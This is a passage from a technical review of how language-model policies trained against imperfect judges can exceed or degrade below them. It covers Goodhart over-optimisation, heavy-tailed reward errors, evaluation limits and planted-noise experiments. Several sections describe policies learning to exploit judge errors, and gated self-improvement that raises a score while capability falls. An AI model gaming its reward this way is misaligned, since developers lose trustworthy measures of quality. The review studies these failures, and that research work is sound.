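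*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a checker that gives each answer 1 or 0, and proves that training doesn't change the relative proportions of the answers that score 1. If the checker reads only the final number, a sound derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same number stay in the same ratio as before training.

Real training can change that ratio, but not because one answer is better. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO without a drift penalty, whichever of the answers the judge treats alike started out most likely eventually takes all the probability. Training would then settle on the sound derivation if the policy already favoured it, and on the lucky guess otherwise.

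Only the policy's prior or outside information can break the tie. The prior includes how the policy generalises. For example, the policy may learn to prefer sound derivations on prompts where the judge can recognise them, then also prefer them where the judge can't. The theorem allows this but doesn't guarantee it. A developer can also give the judge a reference answer or a test to run, but this changes the scores and so, in effect, replaces the judge.

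### Too much optimisation

A judge that ranks most answers correctly can still ruin a policy. Take an invented prompt with three answers. Answer A has a true quality of 0.5 and a judge score of 0.5. Answer B is excellent, with a quality of 1.0, but the judge gives it only 0.8. Answer C is worthless, with a quality of 0, and has a flaw that the judge rewards with a full 1.0. The formula for the optimum gives these results:

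| | A | B | C | Average quality | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.1 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.05 | 1% | 64% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| β = 0.02 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.999 |

As β falls, the policy first moves from A to B, which is a real improvement, and then from B to C. Quality peaks at about 0.83 near β = 0.08, while the judge score keeps rising. If the judge writes answers of quality 0.6, the policy writes better answers than the judge only when β is between about 0.048 and 0.35. Above that range the policy hasn't learned enough from the judge, and below it the policy has picked up too much of the judge's error.

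Differentiating the formula with respect to the optimisation pressure, 1/β, explains the turning point. The average judge score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy, which is never negative. Average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score under the same policy. At the start, quality and score have a correlation of 0.96, because nearly all answers are A or B and the judge ranks those two correctly. Once A has become rare, the main contrast is between B and C, which the judge ranks wrongly, so the covariance turns negative and average quality starts to fall.

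A developer who tested this judge on the starting policy's answers would find it excellent, because answer C would appear about once in a thousand samples.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar example. Its judge score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. A rare answer with an acceptability of 0.4 scores 0.64, while an answer with an acceptability of 0.9 scores 0.62. Because the gap is so small, the policy comes to favor the worse answer only under strong optimization. If the better answer starts out 50 times as likely, the worse one overtakes it only when β falls below about 0.005.

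These examples show that over-optimisation can happen, not that it must. If the best answer had the highest score, unlimited optimisation pressure would lead to that answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that this is unlikely for an agent acting in a complex world. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy. The paper also proves "Goldilocks' law", which states that for any number of bits, some proxy yields better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The limit is a KL penalty, so the theorem describes the same middle range as the three-answer example, but it doesn't specify where that range ends.

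The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality starts to fall, which requires a measure of quality independent of the judge. Another is to reassess and correct the judge on the new policy's answers, but then the judge is no longer fixed.

### When rare scores are extreme

The drift penalty is supposed to keep a policy away from answers like C. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when it succeeds. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the judge's score is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error.

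Kwa and colleagues' answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k above zero. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

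Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, and a policy aims to raise its average score by about 10. It could produce answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, with a KL divergence of about 0.08, or answers scoring above a million in 0.001% of cases, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. The KL divergence shrinks as the policy aims for more extreme scores. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would stay near 10 however extreme the scores.

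A policy that behaves like the starting policy 99.999% of the time will have almost the same true quality, unless quality has extreme values. The judge score can then grow without limit while quality barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist and score well under the penalised objective, but not that training finds them.

They also prove that the average true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, a developer could increase the optimization pressure indefinitely and still get excellent answers.

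The same division appears if a developer discards every answer below a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and a few further conditions hold, the average quality of the surviving answers falls back to its starting level, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality is unbounded, the surviving answers keep getting better.

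Independence between the judge's error and the answer's quality matters as much as the tails. The scores in the three-answer example never exceed 1, so they have no heavy tail, yet quality collapsed because the worst answer also had the largest positive error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Bounding the score, which they suggest to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, therefore rules out infinite rewards but still allows ordinary over-optimisation.

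They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also used an automated search to find strings that the larger reward model would score highly. A policy that produced the best such string 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but the tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

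*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits how much extreme scores can affect the policy. For a broad class of tails, a fixed divergence budget then limits how far the score can rise, but it doesn't ensure any gain in quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes earlier results in which the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines how bad the outcome is. In the weak regime, the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the top-scoring candidates, so further optimisation is useless. In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

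### Answers the policy never writes

Even a perfect judge can reward only the answers the policy samples. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 answers at a time. About one group in 625 will contain a success. The other groups contain only failures, so the policy learns nothing from them.

A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so a run of failures doesn't prove that the model can't produce a good answer. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700.

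Researchers test the limit with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should solve more problems at k = 1, and the starting model should catch up at large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, across several model families and kinds of task, the starting models not only caught up with the trained ones at large k but overtook them.

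Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with long reinforcement learning, with its starting model question by question instead of by average score. They used 3,404 questions and often allowed thousands of attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions at least once, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but it failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

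Whether an ability counts as new can depend on how many attempts the starting model gets. On one graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the trained model solved 88% of problems in a single attempt, while the starting model solved none. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 90%. Very large numbers of attempts can overstate a model's ability, because a checker that tests only final answers will also accept some lucky guesses.

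The formula for the optimum doesn't predict the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that with a correct checker, moving to the optimum never lowers the expected pass@k for any k. The losses must come from something the formula omits, such as how learning on one question changes the answers to others. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) identifies where they arise in arithmetic puzzles with several valid solutions. Training made the policy much less likely to write the first number of an alternative solution, but the policy could still complete the arithmetic once it had started. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the policy's own failed attempts, it completed 17.6% of them correctly.

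Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several searches, each depending on the last. Reinforcement learning enlarged the set of questions the model could solve, while imitation training on the same data shrank it. Reinforcement learning did not enlarge the set of pure reasoning problems the model could solve. The paper attributes the difference to the starting policy, which already contained useful search strategies, though they were rare and scattered.

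*Select and Improve* (2026) examined whether a policy can learn to chain skills it has only used separately. When supervised fine-tuning had included problems with two linked parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had mastered the individual parts. The paper notes a conflicting earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so the question remains open.

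This evidence is consistent with a limit on what a policy can reach from its starting point, but that limit can move. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on problems it can sometimes solve can raise the probability of solutions that it never sampled during training. Outside information moves the limit more directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified the problems a model failed to solve in 256 attempts. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the boundary of what it could solve, trained it with ordinary GRPO, and ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, but fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

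### Measuring a policy that has passed its judge

A developer who wants to stop at the right moment must measure true quality, and the judge becomes less useful for this as the policy improves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly evaluation can fail when the answer key comes from a weaker model. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and every policy under test is right on all of those and on some others. A policy is then marked wrong when it is right and the judge is not, and marked right when both are wrong. This ranks the policies in exactly the reverse order. A policy that is right 85% of the time scores 95%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 85%.

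Real models don't overlap so neatly. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the MMLU knowledge test, as the answer key for ten leading models, their ranking was scrambled but not fully reversed. High accuracy isn't enough to prevent this. If a judge's verdicts on each of two policies are right 85% of the time, its errors can raise one policy's score and lower the other's by 15 points each. Without further assumptions, the judge can reliably rank only policies that differ by more than 30 points.

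The standard remedy is to estimate the judge's bias from a small sample with true labels, then correct its verdicts on a much larger sample. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how far this can reduce the number of true labels needed when every verdict is either right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth, the best unbiased method makes each true label as informative as at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) true labels used without the judge. When the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the policy's answers, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed, even with unlimited verdicts.

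Suppose a policy gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each true label combined with the judge's verdicts is as useful as 1.8 true labels alone. An evaluation that would need 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs about 556 with it.

In tests on MMLU and on a chatbot benchmark, yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of true labels needed by less than a factor of two, often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, so the limit can be higher where checking is easier. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy could make each true label as useful as up to eight without the judge.

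### A cap on selecting the best answer

The judge's errors also limit how much a policy can gain from repeated attempts. Best-of-n takes the highest-scoring of n answers, while rejection sampling draws answers until one scores above a threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how well both methods eventually perform on a single question.

Let π be the share of the policy's answers that are right, and let a and b be the shares of right and wrong answers that score above the threshold. The accuracy of the accepted answers is aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π)). Raising the threshold lowers both a and b, and only their ratio matters. Plotting a against b for every threshold gives the judge's error curve, also called a ROC curve. If both shares shrink to zero together, their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the point where b reaches zero. Calling that slope m, the final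 accuracy is

mπ / (mπ + 1 − π).

If 20% of answers are right and m is 6, neither method can exceed 60%, however many answers it samples. The cap disappears if some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

Dorner and colleagues also show that as β approaches zero, a policy trained on the accept-or-reject verdicts approaches the rejection-sampling distribution for the same threshold, so the cap may also apply to reinforcement learning. In Rad and colleagues' result, by contrast, a judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones trains a policy that is always right. The two results depend on different assumptions about the judge's errors. Rad and colleagues assume random errors, so the judge is equally likely to accept any bad answer. In the resampling model, each answer has a fixed score, so a judge that accepts a wrong answer once will always accept it. If the policy starts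 out right half the time, the same acceptance rates then lead to a policy that is right only two-thirds of the time.

Early results don't reveal the cap, because accuracy with few samples depends on how the judge treats ordinary answers, while accuracy with many depends on how it treats the few top-scoring ones. On one school mathematics question, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same with several different judges up to three samples, and then diverged. Dorner and colleagues prove that early results can be compatible with any final accuracy from zero to 100%. If the slope of the error curve never increases as b grows, extra samples don't reduce accuracy on average, but the eventual gain is still unpredictable.

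*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds the harm from false acceptances for small sample budgets when the system submits a random accepted answer. Compared with using a judge that accepts no wrong answers, accuracy falls by at most the false acceptance rate times the number of samples. At a rate of 1%, the loss is at most ten percentage points with ten samples, but with 100 samples the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the policy's coverage of good answers and the judge's error curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

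### Judges as gates for self-improvement

A system that rewrites itself needs a gate to decide which changes to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can be a perfect gate, one that always finishes and accepts every real improvement and no other change, whatever program it examines.

The proof constructs a program that the gate misjudges. The current system fails at a task, and the proposed replacement runs a copy of the gate on itself. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement also fails the task, so it is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement succeeds, so the gate has missed an improvement. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that such a program exists.

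Moser and colleagues rule out several apparent exceptions. A program that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, without judging them all, also fails. So does a gate that uses randomness and is allowed to err up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a program that defeats the gate, but such a program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

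This limits preference training much less than it may seem to, because it rules out a gate that is right about every possible program, and training needs only a judge that is right often enough on the cases that matter. A gate that requires a formal proof of each improvement can also avoid accepting any bad changes, but it will miss infinitely many good ones.

The guarantees return if the gate scores programs by what they do within a time limit and considers a fixed number of proposals, because it can then run them all and pick one that scores higher, if there is one. The self-referring program no longer works, because running a copy of the gate takes longer than the time limit. Most practical work is bounded in this way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed external evaluator.

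But these guarantees apply only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a flawless bounded gate would accept, even though they make the system steadily worse. With ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but always exceeds the time limit, so its score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough to finish one task in time but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve with unlimited time has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, but nobody has worked out how fast such losses can build up when the updates adapt to the testing schedule.

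## Tests of judges on answers better than their own

The usual reason to expect a policy to exceed its judge is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it can take an hour, and many people who could never write a good novel can recognise one. If the same is true of language models, a judge can recognise answers it could not have produced, and training can move the policy towards them.

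Researchers test judges on a fixed set of answers whose quality the researchers already know, and compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. No policy is trained during the test, so it measures only how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much selecting answers by a judge's scores changes their average quality. A writer produces many answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the researchers discard or down-weight the answers with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the average true quality of the reweighted answers minus that of the original ones. The writer and the judge can be the same model.

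When the judge simply accepts or rejects, the gap has a close connection to Youden's index J, whose sign determines the direction of training in Rad and colleagues' model. Let π again be the share of answers that are right, a and b the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and q = aπ + b(1 − π) the share it accepts overall. Keeping only the accepted answers changes the accuracy by

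aπ/q − π = π(1 − π) · J/q.

If the writer gets some answers right and some wrong on a prompt, the gap on that prompt is positive exactly when J is positive. The judge from the earlier examples, which accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, raises a writer's accuracy from 50% to 67%, but from 95% only to 97%. Because a stronger writer has less room to improve, Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the most the writer could have gained.

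The experiment used Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have had no chat or preference training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two mathematics benchmarks and judged each answer once. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap if they reasoned in writing before scoring. The smallest models mostly had none, although Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of 3.4 points with one multiple-choice form of judging.

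With the most stable methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap was small and showed no such trend. For Qwen-2 72B, it was between 2.1 and 2.5 points with any single judging method, and about 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

Only the largest models, with around 70 billion parameters, gained much from judging their own four-by-four sudoku grids. Qwen-2 72B was right in 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering them by its own judgments raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version was right in 2.1%, and filtering did not help. Sudoku should be ideal for self-judging because a grid is mathematically easier to check than to solve, but the model still has to carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of mathematics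 marking in pretraining and very little sudoku marking.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* challenges the premise more directly. Across several benchmarks and model families, it found that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same problems. The gap can still be positive when this happens. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 88% of the time, so it checks slightly worse than it solves. Filtering out the answers it rejects still raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, because J is 0.6. For training, J on the policy's own answers therefore matters much more than whether judging is generally easier than writing.

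### Recalling facts and recognising them

Song and colleagues got their clearest negative result on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, yet the gap was below one point for every model size. They had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found a large difference between recalling the facts and recognising them. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could recall it. Recognition also lasted longer than recall during further training on unrelated facts.

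GPT 5.4 behaved similarly with real facts. When asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it answered correctly half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.68.

The source of the wrong answers probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Natural Questions test, the model judged its own mistakes, which were answers it already found likely. Davidson and colleagues made their wrong scores by altering true ones. In their test on the weekly Billboard music chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A policy's mistakes are more likely to resemble the neighbouring week's song, so a J measured on arbitrary wrong answers will tend to be too high.

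Outdated facts cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Training on such a judge's preferences does not push a policy toward the current answer.

### Stronger writers make less visible mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of judges on answers better than their own. Each of 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, judged solutions written by all 15. The problems were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. A judge saw one solution at a time, without an answer key, and reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

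Strong writers fail mostly on hard problems, which could distort the comparison. To measure how often judges accepted right answers, the researchers therefore used only problems that every writer sometimes solved. To measure how often judges rejected wrong answers, they used only problems that every writer sometimes got wrong.

Judges accepted most correct answers regardless of which model wrote them, with acceptance rates mostly above 70% and close to 100% for the strongest models. But they rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is also better at mathematics than this judge. It solved about 60% of the problems in one band of hard problems, while the judge solved about 40%.

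The judge therefore accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. If it accepted between 70% and 100% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers, its J on that writer was between 0.38 and 0.68. On Qwen3-32B, its J was at most 0.17, even if it accepted every right answer. These figures are rough because the two rates come from different sets of problems, but the difference is large. If each writer were right half the time and the judge accepted 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers, keeping only accepted answers would raise the share of right answers to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and to at most 55% for Qwen3-32B.

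Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of mistakes stronger writers make. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes from the first six have an even sum. It noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B had little trouble catching the contradiction. Stronger writers tend to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so there is no contradiction to catch. Another model checked almost 99,000 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these flaws in solutions by stronger writers.

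Judges also rejected correct answers because of mistakes in their own solutions, which undermines the idea that judging is a separate, easier skill. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. In the hard set of problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

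On hard reasoning questions with only a few options, this habit made judges worse than a coin toss, so J was negative. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. If the writer's mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong options, the judge accepts half of them because they match its own answer, and J is −0.5.

Choosing a better judge has limited benefit. Models that solved more problems generally judged better, especially on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of the two rates levelled off at around 0.65 (J = 0.3), even as the judges' problem-solving ability increased. With strong writers, GPT-4o improved the results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. The decline in rejections also appeared with two judges that reasoned at length and with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

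These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't describe current judges. The pattern seems to depend more on the relative strength of judge and writer than on when the models were released. Song and colleagues also found it in earlier models. The gap there grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the writer.

Filtering a model's answers with a slightly stronger judge can at least bring the model up to the judge's level. On 181 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 93.8% on its own and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers. GPT-4o's own accuracy was 95.2%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to count as exceeding the judge.

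### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers can also fine-tune a judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined how long such a judge stays useful as writers improve, simulating the improvement with an older and a newer group of writers. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older group solved 17% to 26% and the newer group 42% to 50%. The paper also used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

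Each test showed the judge one right and one wrong answer by the same writer. The judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, so random guessing would earn 25%. The researchers fine-tuned three models as judges on explanations from GPT-4o, using SFT, DPO or both. The older and newer test sets contained the same questions, so only the answers differed.

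The table gives the accuracy of the DPO-trained judges on newer writers' answers to mathematics problems that were not in their training data.

| Judge | Before fine-tuning | Trained on older answers | Trained on older, then newer | Trained on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

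Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones in every setting. With DPO, the drop on mathematics was between 1.6 and 5.5 points. Singh and colleagues read this as a failure to generalise, but the same models did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on newer answers before any fine-tuning. At least some of the drop therefore occurs because newer answers are harder to judge, whatever the judge trained on. The comparison with judges trained on newer answers is better evidence that old training data becomes less useful for judging newer answers. In the table, these judges scored 4.3 to 7.0 points higher than the others on newer answers, and they did almost as well, or slightly better, on older ones.

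Singh and colleagues write that continued training brought Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B close to judges trained from scratch on newer answers, but their results table shows the two models still 4.3 and 3.7 points behind, respectively. Only Llama-3.1-8B closed a substantial part of the gap. The comparison was somewhat unfair to continued training, which used one pass through the newer answers, while training from scratch used three.

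New questions lowered judges' scores more than new answers did. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on new answers to questions it had trained on, but 69.7% on new questions. On MMLU-Pro, moving from older to newer answers lowered scores by less than two points.

These losses are much milder than the collapse that Zhou and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a judge comparing two answers doesn't have to set a threshold for a good answer. It can find both convincing and still prefer the right one. If so, preference pairs would be better to train on than separate verdicts when the policy is strong, though neither study compared the two formats.

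### Creative writing

A judge can fall back on solving the problem when the question is in mathematics or trivia, but fiction and poetry have no right answers. For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Ying, Li and colleagues collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, written by language models in eight genres. They removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators then rated the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the researchers included a pair in the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

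Fourteen prompted language models agreed with the annotators on 53.9% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Written reasoning didn't reliably help. On the English pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% and Claude 4 Opus 61.0%, while the best of the fourteen, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% without extended reasoning.

Four conventional reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7%. Two of them have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so this average is less certain.

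One reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did far better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, and Ying and colleagues attribute its scores to this. But two other models that also reason first scored only between 50% and 63%, so its training data may matter as much as its design. Its result shows that the annotators' preferences follow patterns that a small model can learn.

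A judge that is right 54% of the time could still train a good policy if its errors were random, but these errors don't look random. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges preferred the worse text more often than the better one, and o3 did so in 78% of pairs. The benchmark has at most a few dozen English scripts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but so many judges are unlikely to have favored the worse text by chance. A policy trained on their preferences would probably write scripts that the annotators liked less.

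### Mistakes that have already passed

All of these tests use wrong answers more or less as the writers happened to produce them. But training makes accepted answers more common, so over time the judge sees more of the mistakes it tends to accept.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a simpler case of the same selection, in which a system returns an answer only if a judge accepts it several times in a row. In one example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, but it accepts some much more often than others, so two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Han's formula implies that the judge accepts 51% of the wrong answers that have already passed once, and 78% of those that have passed five times. If it accepts every right answer, J falls from 0.70 on all answers to 0.22 on those that have passed five times, although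 neither the writer nor the judge has changed.

Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their models chose among answers in knockout tournaments, with each round generally adding less accuracy than the one before. They attribute this to the judge's errors, which the surviving answers are more likely to exploit.

The writers in the studies by Zhou, Singh and their colleagues had not trained against the judges, so their mistakes fooled the judges only by accident. A policy rewarded for every accepted answer, however, can learn what gets answers accepted and use it in answers unlike any in the test set. J can then turn negative, even if it was high on all the answers the developer checked.

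Fixed tests can also make a judge look less useful than it is. A policy may learn a skill on prompts where the judge is reliable and apply it to prompts where the judge is unreliable, as Qwen2.5-7B apparently did when 40% of its rewards were reversed. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to train a policy against the judge and measure the policy's true quality during training.

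## Training experiments with errors planted in the judge

The cleanest way to run such a test is to add errors to a correct checker. Researchers pick a task with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or programming, and train one policy with the correct checker. They then train more copies of the starting policy on the same prompts with the same settings, but with a checker that makes a known kind of error at a known rate. Throughout these runs, they use the correct checker only to measure true quality, not to supply rewards. Because the runs differ only in the checker's errors, those errors must cause any drop in quality beyond the usual variation between runs.

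Comparing two real judges reveals less about causes than planting errors does, because real judges differ in many ways at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using other language models to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The policy's true test score peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% when the tests themselves gave the reward. The two runs don't show which of the smaller judge's errors caused the lower score.

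Experiments with planted errors provide evidence on whether a policy can be right more often than the verdicts it learned from. They can't show that a policy writes better answers than its judge, because a checker that compares answers with a key never writes any. Since verdicts and answers are hard to compare directly, the most useful figures are how far the policy ends below a run without planted errors and how far above its own starting point.

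### Rewards flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, ran the experiment described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, despite reversed rewards on 40% of the training questions. For each training question, the program randomly reversed the rewards of all four answers or left them all unchanged. Lower noise rates made even less difference. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

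Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed at 30%, had learned less than the Qwen models even from correct rewards.

Lv and colleagues suspected that Qwen coped so well because its wrong answers still contained useful reasoning. To test this, they replaced the checker with a program that ignored correctness and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy peaked at 70.2% with this reward, then declined because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Most of the rise on MATH-500 therefore required no information about which answers were right, so the 72.0% is weak evidence that a policy can learn which answers are right from noisy verdicts.

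Gupta and Joshi collect other reasons for caution. In one study, random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model had probably seen much of the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

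The effect of random errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner and colleagues kept the error rate at 10% but varied how the errors were spread across basic programming problems, each with three unit tests.

| What the checker flips together | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results for all answers to a prompt | 89.1% | 90.0% |
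| All results for one answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| A single test result for one answer | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Reversing the verdicts on individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while reversing the verdicts on a whole group lowered them by less than one. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the way GRPO calculates advantages could explain a difference. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard prompt and all are wrong. If the checker reverses the whole group, all eight receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is still zero and the error has no effect. If it reverses only one verdict, that wrong answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and training makes it more likely.

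In a group with both right and wrong answers, reversing all the rewards changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average push on the policy is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, ignoring GRPO's limits on step size. At p = 10%, the push keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. Flipping 10% of verdicts independently puts at least one error into 57% of groups of eight, and these errors can change which answers rank above the others. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to be milder, but they trained with an algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group.

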